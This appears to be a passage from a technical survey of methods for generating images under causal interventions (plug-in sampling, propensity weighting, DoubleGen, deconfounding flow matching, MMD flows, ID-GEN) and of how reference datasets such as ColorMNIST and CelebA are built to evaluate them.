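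CausalGAN works this way, except that a label generator supplies the traits. Later systems replace the GAN with variational autoencoders, normalizing flows or diffusion models.

Nothing compares the outcome model's pictures with real ones after training, so its errors pass into the result. If a fifth of the men requested as blond came out with brown hair, 24% of the generated men would be blond instead of 30%, and generating more pictures would not correct this. Errors are also most likely for blond men, because they make up 3% of the training set but 30% of the target for men. If X is a picture or a long medical record that a model has to generate first, errors in X carry over into Y as well.

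Chen and colleagues limit this problem for graphs with many small variables by training a separate diffusion model to generate each variable from its parents in a known graph. They prove that the error depends on the number of dimensions in the largest group made up of a variable and its parents, rather than on the total. That number can be much smaller than the total for the cell-signalling data in their tests. The method doesn't help with the hair-colour graph, because both labels are parents of the 12,288-dimensional picture, so the largest group contains every variable.

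### Weighting the training images

Weighting needs no outcome model. Let e(x) be the propensity P(A=a | X=x) and ê(x) an estimate of it. One multiplies the loss of each picture with label a by its inverse propensity and trains the generator on

(1/n) Σᵢ (1{Aᵢ=a} / ê(Xᵢ)) × ℓ(θ, Yᵢ),

where 1{Aᵢ=a} is 1 for pictures with the label a and 0 for the rest. As in the earlier calculation for blond men, these weights restore the population's proportions. The result is an ordinary generator that turns noise into pictures and doesn't need X.

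As the effective sample sizes showed, a few pictures from rare cells can dominate the average, which makes some training steps very different from others. Dance and colleagues use batches of 64 pictures for CelebA. These would contain about two blond men on average, and about one batch in seven would contain none. A weighted model would learn nothing about blond men from those batches, and then in the next batch one or two faces would each count ten times.

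Errors in the propensities also directly distort the weighted hair-color shares. If the estimate for blond men were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the 600 blond men would count as 3,000 rather than 6,000. The brown-haired men would still count as 14,000, so the blond share would be 17.6% instead of 30%.

### DoubleGen: combining the two

DoubleGen, published in September 2025, uses both auxiliary models, the outcome model and the propensity model. For each person i in the training set, whatever their label, the outcome model generates a picture Ŷᵢ that has the requested label a and that person's traits Xᵢ. The final generator then trains on this risk function:

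R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(θ, Ŷᵢ) + (1{Aᵢ=a} / ê(Xᵢ)) × (ℓ(θ, Yᵢ) − ℓ(θ, Ŷᵢ)) ]

The first term is the loss on the generated picture. If the request is for women, it is the only term for the men in the dataset, since there are no photographs of them as women. For a woman, the bracket on the right compares the loss on her real photograph with the loss on a generated picture of a woman with the same hair colour. The inverse propensity scales this difference up because she also stands for people with her hair colour who are not women. Leaving out the second term gives plug-in training, and setting ℓ(θ, Ŷᵢ) to zero gives weighting.

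The algorithm splits the data in half and trains a pair of auxiliary models on each half. It then applies each pair to the half that pair was not trained on, so the correction uses real pictures that the outcome model cannot have memorised. The exact formula averages over every picture the outcome model could generate for person i, but training can instead sample new pictures as it proceeds.

To see why one correct auxiliary model is enough, consider only the people with some trait x. Let L be the average loss on real pictures from their cell and L̂ the average loss on the outcome model's pictures. A share e of these people have the label a, so their average contribution to the risk and its error are

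contribution = L̂ + (e/ê) × (L − L̂)

error = contribution − L = (L̂ − L) × (1 − e/ê).

The error is zero if the outcome model is right (L̂ = L) or if the propensity is right (ê = e).

In the CelebA test, 10 out of every 100 blond people are men. If the request is for men and the propensity is right, each of the 10 real photographs of men has a weight of 10, for a total of 100. The generated pictures have a weight of 1 for each of the 90 women and 1 − 10 = −9 for each of the 10 men. These weights add up to zero, so the generated pictures cancel out on average, however bad they are.

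When both models are wrong, their errors multiply, which usually makes the combined error smaller. The same algebra applies to any feature of the pictures. For example, if 40% of blond men smile, but the outcome model generates smiles for 50% of them and the estimated propensity is 0.125 instead of 0.1, plug-in sampling gives 50%. Weighting gives 0.8 × 40% = 32%, because blond men get too little weight. The combination gives 50% + 0.8 × (40% − 50%) = 42%.

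But the combination can also do worse than plug-in sampling. Double robustness protects against only one wrong model. If both are wrong, a propensity estimate that is much too low can magnify the other model's error. For example, with an estimated propensity of 0.04, e/ê is 2.5 and the result is 50% + 2.5 × (40% − 50%) = 25%, which is further from the true 40% than the plug-in estimate of 50%.

*DoubleGen* proves a bound on the excess loss of the trained generator. The bound has the usual terms for the network's limited flexibility and the finite sample, plus the product of the squared errors of the inverse propensities and the outcome model. It assumes that the inverse propensities have an upper limit, so the guarantee still depends on overlap. If the product term is small enough, a DoubleGen diffusion model approaches the target at nearly the same rate as an ordinary diffusion model trained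 on pictures from the target.

The same risk function works with any generator whose training minimises an average loss. *DoubleGen* applies it to diffusion models, flow matching and language models. But the outcome model is itself a full image generator, so the user has to train a second complicated model first.

### Starting from observed images

Deconfounding flow matching, a May 2026 method from Dance and colleagues, makes the final generator's task easier by starting from observed pictures of the requested group instead of the usual random noise. In flow matching, a network v_θ(y, t) gives a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each pixel value of picture y should change at time t. Generation follows this velocity from t=0 to t=1.

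The loss is

ℒ(θ) = E ‖ v_θ((1−t)Y₀ + tY₁, t) − (Y₁ − Y₀) ‖²

For women, Y₀ is a random observed picture of a woman, Y₁ is a random picture from the target, and t is a random time between 0 and 1. The network receives a blend of the two pictures and learns to predict the difference between them, which is the direction of the straight line from Y₀ to Y₁. Many lines pass through similar blends in different directions, so the best prediction is the average direction. Following these average directions carries the observed collection to the target collection, although a single picture generally won't end up at the picture it was paired with in training.

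A flow that starts from observed pictures of women has less to change than one that starts from noise, because the observed women already look like the women in the target and only their proportions differ. On CelebA, the average squared velocity per pixel value was 0.27 for a flow from observed pictures and 1.19 for a flow from noise. Starting from noise can also restrict what a flow can produce. A continuous transformation cannot split one connected cloud of points into separate clouds, and a sufficiently smooth one cannot produce heavier tails than it started with. Overlap gives the observed distribution and the target the same support and similar tails, so the deconfounding flow doesn't have to split clouds or make tails heavier.

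Pictures Y₁ from the target are still missing, so Dance and colleagues replace them as DoubleGen does. They use each real picture of a woman with hair colour x as an endpoint with weight 1/ê(x). For every person in the dataset, they also use a generated picture of a woman as an endpoint, with weight 1 − 1/ê(x) if that person is a woman and 1 if not.

The new starting point complicates the theory behind the correction, which relies on influence functions. An influence function measures how an estimate would change if one observation counted slightly more. When a flow starts from noise, counting one woman's picture more changes only the estimate of the target. When it starts from observed pictures, hers also becomes a more common starting point. The influence function therefore has an additional term:

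(1{A=a} / P(A=a)) × (χ(Y) − E[χ(Y) | A=a])

Here χ(y) is the average gradient of the loss for flows from the picture y to random pictures in the target. The training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust θ.

Calculating χ for every picture would take a lot of computation. Dance and colleagues avoid this by using the group's own pictures as starting points, each equally often, and averaging the correction over the same pictures. The additional term then adds up differences from the group's mean, which always sum to zero. For example, if three pictures had gradients of 2, 4 and 9, the mean would be 5 and the differences would be −3, −1 and 4.

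The usual proof that such an estimator is as precise as possible does not apply when the pictures are reused this way, so the researchers supply a new one. The new proof still requires the auxiliary models to be trained on separate data. In the image experiments, the researchers trained everything on the same pictures to save computation and keep more data, and they say the guarantee does not cover these results.

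To generate an image of a woman, one takes a training photograph of a woman, adds a little random noise, and follows the velocity to t=1. Much of the original face remains, which helps accuracy, but a user who needs pictures of people who don't exist should check how closely the results resemble the original photographs.

### Pairing similar images

In the basic method, Y₀ and Y₁ are independent. About 49% of the starting women and 30% of the target women are blond, so the hair colour changes in 0.491 × 0.7 + 0.509 × 0.3 ≈ 50% of the pairs, although only 19.1% of the women need a different colour. The two pictures in a pair usually show different people as well. The network averages over these conflicting directions, and the paths it learns can be strongly curved.

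The optimal-transport variant pairs each target picture with a similar starting picture. For every batch, it measures the squared pixel distance between a set of generated target pictures and a set of observed ones. A procedure called Sinkhorn's algorithm then finds a loose matching with a small total distance. A target picture y gets the observed picture Ỹⱼ as its partner with probability proportional to

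exp( bⱼ − ‖y − Ỹⱼ‖² / ε ).

bⱼ ensures that each observed picture serves as a starting point about equally often. A small ε allows only close matches, while a large one makes the pairing almost random. On CelebA, this matching lowered the average squared velocity further, from 0.27 to 0.12. The matching uses pixel distance, so it favors similar backgrounds as well as similar faces.

The pairing depends on pictures from the outcome model, so a bad outcome model produces bad pairs, and correct propensities no longer guarantee the right result. Dance and colleagues developed a partial remedy, which reweights the generated pictures before matching so that certain averages agree with doubly robust estimates. They did not use it for CelebA because of the computation it requires.

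They did use it in a test with points on a plane, where they knew the true propensities and outcome distributions and could deliberately make either one wrong. The wrong propensity was 0.5 for everyone, and the wrong outcome model shifted every point by 2 along both axes. The table shows the sliced Wasserstein distance from the target, which compares two sets of points along many directions, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better. All four methods start from the observed group.

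| Method | Both models right | Propensity wrong | Outcome model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in only | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Weighting only | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Combined, random pairs | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Combined, optimal transport | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Plug-in training did best when the outcome model was perfect, because the correction adds random variation and there was no error to correct. It did by far the worst when the outcome model was wrong. The performance of the combined methods changed little in either case. The researchers made only one model wrong at a time, so the test does not show what happens when both are wrong, which is the usual situation with real data.

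The CelebA test cannot show the benefit of combining the models either. Its only trait is hair colour, and Dance and colleagues estimate each propensity by counting the pictures in the cells. With these propensities, the weights of the generated pictures in each cell add up to zero, as they did for the 100 blond people. With random pairs, the combined loss is therefore the weighted loss plus random variation, whatever the outcome model generates. Combining the models can only help when there are too many traits to estimate propensities by counting and both auxiliary models are uncertain.

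### Interventional MMD flow

*Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow*, from November 2026, avoids training a new generator for each intervention. An encoder first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder can turn codes back into pictures. Both then stay fixed. The method estimates how codes should be distributed in the target, then moves a set of codes until their distribution matches that estimate.

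A kernel mean embedding describes the target. A kernel k(z, z′) scores the similarity of two codes. The embedding of a distribution gives each possible code's average similarity to codes drawn from that distribution. With a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same embedding only if they are identical. The distance between two embeddings is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

Let φ(Zᵢ) be the function that gives the similarity of picture i's code Zᵢ to every other code, and let m̂(a, x) be an estimate of the average of this function in the cell with A=a and X=x. For an intervention that sets A to a, the corrected embedding is

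ĥ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m̂(a, Xᵢ) + (1{Aᵢ=a} / ê(Xᵢ)) × (φ(Zᵢ) − m̂(a, Xᵢ)) ].

This has the same form as DoubleGen's risk function, with the similarity function in place of the loss. But DoubleGen's correction depends on θ, so training has to recompute it at every step, while ĥ stays the same once estimated. The estimate m̂ comes from a regression, so no model has to generate pictures for each cell. A more general version of the formula covers soft interventions.

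The error bound is again a product. Write w for the true weights, ŵ for the estimated ones, m for the true cell averages and h for the true embedding of the target. Apart from the random error of a finite sample,

‖ĥ − h‖ ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖ × ‖m̂ − m‖,

where the norms on the right are root-mean-square errors. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the embedding is off by at most 0.02. The paper proves that the error in the velocity of each code is at most a constant times this product.

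To generate M pictures, one starts with the codes of M observed pictures, called particles, and repeatedly updates every particle uⱼ:

uⱼ ← uⱼ − η × [ (1/M) Σₗ ∇k(uⱼ, uₗ) − ∇s(uⱼ) ], where s(z) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(z, Zᵢ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which moving uⱼ raises the similarity fastest, and η is the step size. The first term in the brackets pushes the particles apart. The second pulls them towards the codes of real pictures, with a strength cᵢ that comes from the corrected embedding. If the propensities are computed from cell counts, the strengths for the 5,600 brown-haired women add up to 0.7 and those for the 5,400 blond women to 0.3. The particles start out 49% blond, so the repulsion among them is stronger than the pull towards the blond women's codes, and some move towards brown hair. The decoder turns the final codes into pictures.

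On CelebA, the corrected embedding had the same average FID as weighting alone, 11.567, which is expected if the generated part of the correction cancels.

Each update brings the cloud closer to the estimated target if the step is small enough, but the cloud can still get stuck before it matches the target. The paper's guarantee of convergence therefore also assumes that the velocities stay large enough while the cloud is far from the target. Even under this assumption, more updates reduce the remaining distance but can amplify errors in the estimated embedding. The guarantee covers only smooth kernels, and the paper includes a variant with a different kernel and update rule.

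The encoder and decoder set another limit. If the encoder gives two different pictures the same code, matching the codes cannot ensure that each picture appears as often as it should. The method still needs a generator, since the decoder has to draw the faces, but it avoids training for each new intervention. Fitting takes seconds instead of hours, although moving the particles takes longer than sampling from a trained flow. The particles also influence one another, so the pictures are not independent draws, and a user who wants more pictures has to move another set of particles.

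### When a confounder has no label

To sample from an interventional distribution, all these methods still need X to include every confounder. But some causal graphs make it possible to calculate the effect of an intervention even when a confounder is hidden. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) turns such calculations into image generators with an algorithm called ID-GEN.

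Their opening example is medical. An X-ray (A) influences a diagnosis (D), which influences a written report (Y). The hospital is a hidden confounder, because it affects both the X-rays and the style of the reports. As long as the X-ray affects the report only through the diagnosis, and the hospital does not affect the diagnosis directly, the formula is

P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_d P(D=d | A=a) × Σ_a′ P(Y | D=d, A=a′) × P(A=a′).

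Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients, and 80% of X-rays at the first and 20% at the second show a shadow. Doctors at both hospitals diagnose pneumonia in 90% of patients with a shadow and 10% of those without. At the first hospital, 90% of reports are long for patients with the diagnosis and 60% for those without it. At the second, the figures are 40% and 10%. In the combined records, 77% of reports on X-rays with a shadow are long, against 23% of the others, and most of that gap comes from differences between the hospitals.

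The formula recovers the true effect from records that don't include the hospital. Among patients whose X-ray shows a shadow, 80% of reports with the diagnosis are long, compared with 50% of reports without it. Among the other patients, the shares are 50% and 20%. Half of all X-rays show a shadow, so averaging the two groups equally gives 65% with the diagnosis and 35% without it. Setting the X-ray to one with a shadow therefore leads to long reports in 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35% = 62% of cases, and setting it to one without a shadow leads to long reports in 38%.

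To sample from this distribution, ID-GEN trains one generator for the diagnosis given the X-ray and another for the report given the diagnosis and an X-ray. During sampling, the diagnosis generator gets the chosen X-ray, but the report generator gets a second X-ray drawn at random from the population, which restores the ordinary mix of hospitals. For other graphs, the algorithm similarly breaks the problem into parts, trains a conditional generator for each variable involved, and connects the generators into a network.

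One test used coloured digits in a more complicated graph. A hidden variable linked the final digit's colour to the colour of an earlier picture, and so indirectly to the colour of the digit the researchers intervened on. After they set that digit to red, the final digit should have had each of six colours about 17% of the time. An ordinary conditional diffusion model produced 45% green and 2% magenta digits. ID-GEN produced 24% green and 11% magenta, which is closer to the target but still uneven.

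Rahman and colleagues prove that ID-GEN can sample from every interventional distribution that the observed data and the graph determine. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that every combination of values has a positive probability, and that the trained generators are perfect. In practice, ID-GEN has the same weakness as plug-in sampling, and the weakness can be worse because, for some graphs, one generator is trained on another's output.

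When the data and the graph don't determine the answer, the algorithm reports failure. This would happen with the unlabelled film premieres in the smiling example, because a smile changes the photograph directly, with no intermediate step to measure, like the diagnosis.

### What a male-to-female translation adds

Rahman and colleagues also used ID-GEN to examine two models trained on CelebA that turn a photograph of a man into one of a woman. StarGAN is a GAN, and EGSDE is a diffusion-type model. In the causal graph, the original photograph determines the labels Male and Young, which share a hidden confounder, and the photograph and both labels influence the translated picture. They estimated how often a translation under do(Male=0) adds each of CelebA's forty attributes, using a classifier to label the picture before and after translation.

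The hidden confounder does not matter for the calculation. ID-GEN draws an original photograph and its age label together, sets Male to 0 and runs the translation program. This again applies the adjustment formula, with the photograph and the age label as X. Like typing "a woman" in a prompt, setting Male to 0 changes a program's input rather than anyone's sex.

EGSDE added lipstick to 82% of the pictures, heavy makeup to 69%, the label Attractive to 38% and the label Young to 25%. Among people the classifier had not already labelled Young, the share who gained that label must have been higher than 25%, because only they could gain it. StarGAN added each attribute to at most about 30% of the pictures.

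The paper's appendix mentions 850 generated samples but gives different percentages for EGSDE, including 87.5% for lipstick and 29.16% for Young. All six appendix percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests they come from a much smaller batch.

Rahman and colleagues treat makeup and lipstick as changes that a translation from male to female should make, and changes to the Young and Attractive attributes as spurious. They acknowledge that the true causal relationships are unknown and that this division is an assumption based on expert knowledge. By this standard StarGAN also does badly, because it adds too little makeup. Someone who thinks a woman in a picture doesn't need to wear makeup would prefer StarGAN's handling of it.

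The results for Young and Attractive are also hard to attribute to the change of sex. The reported shares are not compared with those under do(Male=1), which would show whether EGSDE makes people look younger even when it does not change their sex. If the classifier learned from CelebA that women tend to have the label Young, it may also apply that label more readily to any face that looks female.

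*DoubleGen* reports that 58% of the faces in CelebA's training images are female, 47% wear lipstick and 38% wear heavy makeup. If almost none of the men wear either, about 81% of the women wear lipstick and 66% wear heavy makeup. The shares in EGSDE's translations are almost the same, at 82% and 69%, so on makeup the translations match the observed distribution of women. Under a target that held makeup at its population proportions, 47% of the translated faces would wear lipstick.

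## How reference images for the target are assembled

Evaluating a model's pictures as a whole, rather than counting a single trait such as lipstick, requires reference images to compare them with. Ideally, these would be a random sample from the target distribution, but every photograph in a dataset comes from the observed distribution. Some researchers avoid this problem by making the pictures with their own program, which they can rerun under the intervention. Others select or reweight real photographs, which makes the test more realistic but leaves more room for errors in the reference set.

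### Running a known program again

Dance and colleagues based their digit test, ColorMNIST, on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. To make a training picture, their program picks a random colour value X between 0 (blue) and 1 (red), chooses the digit by the logistic rule given earlier, and selects a handwritten example of that digit. It then colours the digit with red in proportion to X and blue in proportion to 1 − X.

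To make the reference images, the researchers fix the digit and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Every picture in the reference for 6 shows a 6, with a colour drawn at random, independently of the digit. They make 5,000 pictures for each digit. About 500 of the 5,000 sixes come from the bluest tenth of the colour scale, where the training data have hardly any sixes when the slope is 10.

The same approach works with more digits. Another version uses the digits 0, 1 and 6, and the probability of each is proportional to exp(−2(x − c)²), where c is 0 for the digit 0, 1/2 for the digit 1 and 1 for the digit 6. At the blue end, 57% of the training pictures show a 0, 35% a 1 and 8% a 6. The reference again has 5,000 pictures of each digit, with all colours equally likely.

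The colour value X of a ColorMNIST image can be calculated from its pixels. The total red intensity R is X times the amount of ink, and the total blue intensity B is (1 − X) times that amount, so R / (R + B) equals X whatever the digit's shape. This ratio averages 0.5 in the target, and *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* reports an average of 0.501 for its reference images. The ratio can therefore be used to check a model's colours separately from its digit shapes.

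The reference is less useful for detecting copied handwriting. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* draws the handwriting for its training set and its reference from the same MNIST images, and it can pick an image more than once. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so a training set with 10,000 sixes would use about 81% of the available ones. About the same share of reference sixes would then repeat the handwriting of a training picture, usually in another colour. A model that memorised the training digits and learned only to recolour them could match this reference very closely.

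ColorMNIST also satisfies the formula's assumptions by design, since colour is the only influence that the digit and the picture share and every label is correct. Good results on it show that a method can recover the target from confounded data, but not that the formula describes an intervention in real photographs, where something unrecorded may influence both the label and the picture. A program can include such a hidden influence, as in the earlier digit test with a hidden variable. Reference images made by running that kind of program again would reveal a model's error, because they would not depend on the formula.

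In one test, *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* applies the same idea to a soft intervention, using dSprites, a set of computer-drawn white shapes. The program draws two random numbers that determine which of three shapes appears, which of six sizes it has, and the point around which its position varies. The intervention shifts half of the positions, moving a shape that would have been in the middle by about 5 steps along each axis of a grid with 31 steps per side. The researchers draw new shapes, sizes and positions from the altered program, so the reference is an exact sample from the target. In further experiments, they average the results over ten such samples, which reduces the influence of chance.

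dSprites requires a fairly mild correction. Because the program is known, one can calculate the exact weight each training picture needs, and no weight is below 0.5. By Kish's formula, the 20,000 training pictures carry about as much information as 13,000 pictures from the target. In ColorMNIST with a slope of 10, by contrast, 10,000 sixes carried only as much as about 1,300 from the target. Success on dSprites is therefore little evidence that a method can handle weak overlap. The intervention also leaves the mix of shapes and sizes unchanged, so a model that returned training pictures would get both right and fail only on position.

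Sometimes a reference doesn't require a new run. In the example with points on a plane, A has no effect, so both targets equal the distribution of all the points. Pooling the two observed groups therefore gives a correct reference for both targets.

### Real photographs from four cells

Real faces can't be regenerated by rerunning a program, so Dance and colleagues create the confounding themselves through their choice of training photographs. They combine CelebA's official training and validation images and apply the label filters described earlier, which leave only people with blond or brown hair. Then they sort the remaining photographs into four cells by sex and hair colour.

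They draw 20,000 training images from these cells in the confounded proportions, and a separate reference set of 2,000 images for each sex. Each reference set has 1,400 images of people with brown hair and 600 of people with blond hair, matching the target of 30% blond. No photograph is in both the training set and a reference set.

The number of blond men in CelebA limits the size of the test. The training set needs 600 and the men's reference needs another 600, so at least 1,200 must remain after filtering. CelebA has perhaps 1,800 in total, since about 15% of its 202,599 faces are blond and Nam and colleagues estimated that 5.85% of the blond people in their CelebA training data were men. Some of these 1,800 are in the official test images, which Dance and colleagues do not use, and the filters remove others. A training set of 40,000 with the same proportions would need 1,200 blond men,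 which together with the 600 in the reference would be practically every blond man in CelebA.

Since the reference consists of real photographs, a model has to get faces, backgrounds and lighting right as well as hair colour. But the reference also reflects every other difference between the cells. In the earlier example, where 80% of blond women and 60% of brown-haired women were young, 66% of the women in the reference would be young. An intervention that did not change people's ages would give 61%, but a model that produced 61% would match the reference less well than one that produced 66%.

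Pose and lighting can cause the same problem. Suppose many of the blond men are musicians on stage, while most brown-haired men are actors at premieres. The men's reference then contains many stage-lit images, and a model that has learned to put blond men under stage lights matches it well. The reference cannot show whether the model should make that association.

Label errors can be especially common in a small cell. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, about 4% of the images labeled Male were mislabeled. These make up about 1.7% of all CelebA images, which means that roughly one woman in 35 was labeled Male. If annotators made this mistake equally often with blond women, about 800 of the roughly 1,800 images in the cell of blond men would show women. The true number may be much lower, because blond women may be easier to classify than other women. If the cell does contain such errors, a model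 that generates only men will be further from the reference than one that reproduces the errors.

Comparison with this reference also doesn't reliably distinguish new faces from those in the training set. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, and the random draw splits it by photograph rather than by person, so the same person can appear in both sets. Suppose a man has ten photographs in the blond cell, one of them is in the reference, and each of the other nine has a one-in-three chance of being in the training set. The probability that at least one of those nine is in the training set is about 97%. This overlap favours methods that preserve much of a training photograph, such as the flows that start from observed pictures.

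In the extreme case, a program could return the 600 blond men from the training set and 1,400 of its brown-haired men. This collection would have the right hair colours and realistic faces, and would match the reference about as well as another random draw from the cells, even though the program had not generated anything.

The filters remove everyone with black hair from both the training set and the reference, so the test does not measure how a method would handle those people.

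### Hiding part of a complete dataset

When there are too many traits to sort photographs into cells, researchers can still build a test with a known answer. *DoubleGen* does this for Amazon product reviews. The researchers keep only reviews of verified purchases and set some of them aside for evaluation. They give the rest an artificial treatment at random, with a known probability that depends on 38 traits of the product, such as its category. About 3.5% of these reviews receive the treatment and keep their text. The researchers replace the text of the others with random reviews of unverified purchases.

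The model is meant to generate reviews as they would look if all of them had been treated, and the reviews set aside for evaluation provide the reference. Books rarely received the treatment, so a language model trained only on treated reviews used the word "book" or "books" in 0.24% of its reviews. The figure for the DoubleGen version was 4.4%, close to the 4.2% in the evaluation data.

The same design would work for faces. Researchers could start with photographs of smiling people, hide most of those with beards or glasses, and test whether a model restores the original proportions of each. The complete collection would provide a reference for any number of traits, without the need to fill a separate cell for each combination. But the test still wouldn't show whether a method can handle unrecorded confounders, because the researchers would choose the rule for hiding photographs.

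### What if every celebrity smiled?

The face experiment in *DoubleGen* aims to generate celebrity photographs as they would look if everyone smiled. It uses the confounding already in CelebA, so the correct distribution of images is unknown. Traits such as earrings are more common among smiling faces, 26% of which have earrings, compared with 19% overall. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 78,080 are labeled Smiling, and the researchers keep another 39,829 for testing.

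Women make up 58% of all faces but 65% of the smiling faces, and about 54% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling. If sex were the only confounder, giving each smiling woman a weight of 1/0.54 and each smiling man a weight of 1/0.40 would restore the share of women among the smiling faces to 58%.

The experiment adjusts for 31 other CelebA labels. The researchers leave out eight that smiling could plausibly change, including Mouth Slightly Open, High Cheekbones and Rosy Cheeks. Holding these at their population proportions would remove part of the effect of smiling. But they adjust for Narrow Eyes, which smiling probably affects too. In CelebA, 59% of people with narrow eyes are smiling, compared with 48% of everyone. The target therefore keeps the current proportion of people with narrow eyes, which would probably be higher if everyone smiled.

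Decision trees estimate the propensities. To get a smiling picture for a person with given labels, the outcome model picks one at random from the 200 smiling images with the most similar labels, which is much simpler than using a second image generator.

The held-out images have the same kind of confounding as the training images. To turn them into a reference, the researchers fit new auxiliary models of the same kinds to the held-out data and combine them into doubly robust weights. For a nearest-neighbour outcome model, DoubleGen's formula gives smiling image j a weight proportional to

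1/ê(Xⱼ) + Σᵢ (1 − 1{Aᵢ=a} / ê(Xᵢ)) / 200,

where the sum covers everyone whose 200 neighbours include image j. The first term is the usual inverse propensity. The sum corrects it where the propensities don't fit the data. Suppose image j is a neighbour of 100 people with an estimated propensity of 0.4, and 40 of them are smiling. The 60 others each add 1/200, and the 40 smiling people each subtract 1.5/200, so the correction is zero. If 50 were smiling, image j would lose 0.125 from its weight.

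Finally, the researchers draw 10,000 images with replacement according to these weights. The formula can produce negative weights, which cannot serve as probabilities, and the researchers do not explain how they handle them. About 19,000 of the held-out images should show smiling people, so even with equal weights, 10,000 draws would include only about 7,800 different photographs.

The researchers also train models with deliberately bad auxiliary models. The wrong outcome model uses only dark-haired people, and the wrong propensity model gives lighter-haired people a quarter of their proper weight. Both errors should produce too many images of dark-haired people. The reference does not contain these errors.

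The table shows the Fréchet distance from the reference, relative to an ordinary diffusion model trained on smiling faces. Lower is better. One column uses features from a face-recognition network, and the other from a general image classifier. Recall, also measured with the face-recognition network, is roughly the share of reference faces that resemble some generated face.

| Auxiliary models | Method | Distance, face features | Distance, general features | Recall |
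|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Both right | Plug-in | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Both right | Weighting | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Both right | DoubleGen | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Outcome model wrong | Plug-in | 1.90 | 1.76 | 0.34 |
| Outcome model wrong | DoubleGen | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Propensity wrong | Weighting | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Propensity wrong | DoubleGen | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
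| Both wrong | DoubleGen | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

"Right" here means only that the researchers did not spoil the auxiliary model. When both auxiliary models were right, all three corrections reduced the distance by 10–14%, and the differences between them are too small to rank the methods. Recall also rose, but the share of generated faces that resembled reference faces fell slightly, from 38% to 34–36%.

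DoubleGen succeeded most clearly when the outcome model was wrong. That error roughly doubled the distance for plug-in training but hardly affected DoubleGen. When the propensity model was wrong, DoubleGen did better than weighting on face features but worse on general features, where it barely improved on the ordinary model. When both auxiliary models were wrong, it was no better than the ordinary model by either distance.

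These scores also depend on the quality of the reference. If a distance obeys the triangle inequality, an imperfect reference can change a model's score by at most the distance between the reference and the true target:

| d(model, reference) − d(model, target) | ≤ d(reference, target)

If the target is 58% women but the reference images are 60% women, a model that generates 60% women will appear to match the target exactly, and a model that generates 58% will appear to be off by two percentage points.

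The reference adjusts for the same 31 labels as the trained models, so it shares any bias from missing labels, such as the surplus of red carpets in the film-premiere example. A model with the same surplus would match it. Fitting new auxiliary models to separate images partly protects against chance errors in the training data, but not against weaknesses of the methods. For example, the nearest-neighbour search gives a difference in sex no more weight than a difference in necklaces, so for a woman with an unusual combination of labels, some of the 200 "most similar" faces could be men. This is more likely in the held-out data, which has only about a quarter as many smiling faces.

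### References that are blurred on purpose

*Geometry Adaptive Counterfactual Distribution Learning with Diffusion-Guided Smoothing* (Kim, 2026) uses the same smiling-faces design for density estimation rather than for generating new faces. A pretrained network and some fixed transformations turn each photograph into a point with 500, 2,500 or 10,000 coordinates, and the method estimates how densely the target's points lie in different parts of that space.

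Kim smooths the data by spreading each point into a small cloud. One smoothing rule spreads the point equally in all directions. Another uses a diffusion model to learn the directions in which the data vary and shapes the cloud to match. For each rule, Kim uses held-out data to independently construct a reference, which is a smoothed version of the target. The comparisons use only a projection of the data onto two or three numbers.

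These references allow a fair comparison between estimators that use the same rule. With the diffusion-based rule, adding a doubly robust correction gave lower errors than plug-in estimation. But the test cannot show which rule describes the faces better, because each rule has a different reference. Kim therefore compares the rules only by how quickly their errors shrink as the sample grows.

If half of the points lie at 0 and half at 1, spreading each point into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 merges the two groups into a single hump. An estimator that uses this rule can match its reference perfectly without showing that there were two groups. The projection can hide differences in the same way. The adjustment also still depends on CelebA's labels, so the film-premiere problem remains.

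### Faces edited to show the other sex

A reference for the target is a collection of images with certain proportions. A unit-level test instead needs pairs of images, one of a real person and one of how that person would look with a different sex. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues made two sets of such pairs to test image classifiers. They edited photographs from the face datasets CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that changes a picture according to a written instruction.

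The editor often failed. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three considered correct. This left 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of the 632 LFW pairs. Five other people then checked these pairs. By majority vote, the perceived sex had changed correctly in about 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of about 96% of the CelebA pairs and 94% of the LFW pairs.

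The instructions for the first group listed nine features that an edit could change, including facial hair, jawline and hairline. The researchers added makeup to the list, although it is not a sex characteristic, because the editor tended to remove it when changing women's faces. If a classifier's output depends on makeup, the test may therefore count this as an effect of sex.

The pairs can show whether a classifier changes its answer when the picture changes in these ways. An ordinary hair-colour classifier changed its answer for 10.3% of the CelebA pairs, while one trained to treat both pictures in a pair alike did so for 2.5%. But the second classifier treated women and men less equally on the original test photographs. Among people with the same true hair colour, how often it gave a particular answer differed between the sexes by up to 51 percentage points, compared with 47 for the ordinary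 classifier.

Jung and colleagues explain this with traits such as hair length, which is associated with sex but should not change in the edits. A classifier that treats long hair as a sign of blondness can give the same answer for both pictures in a pair, but it will still treat women and men differently on average because more women have long hair.

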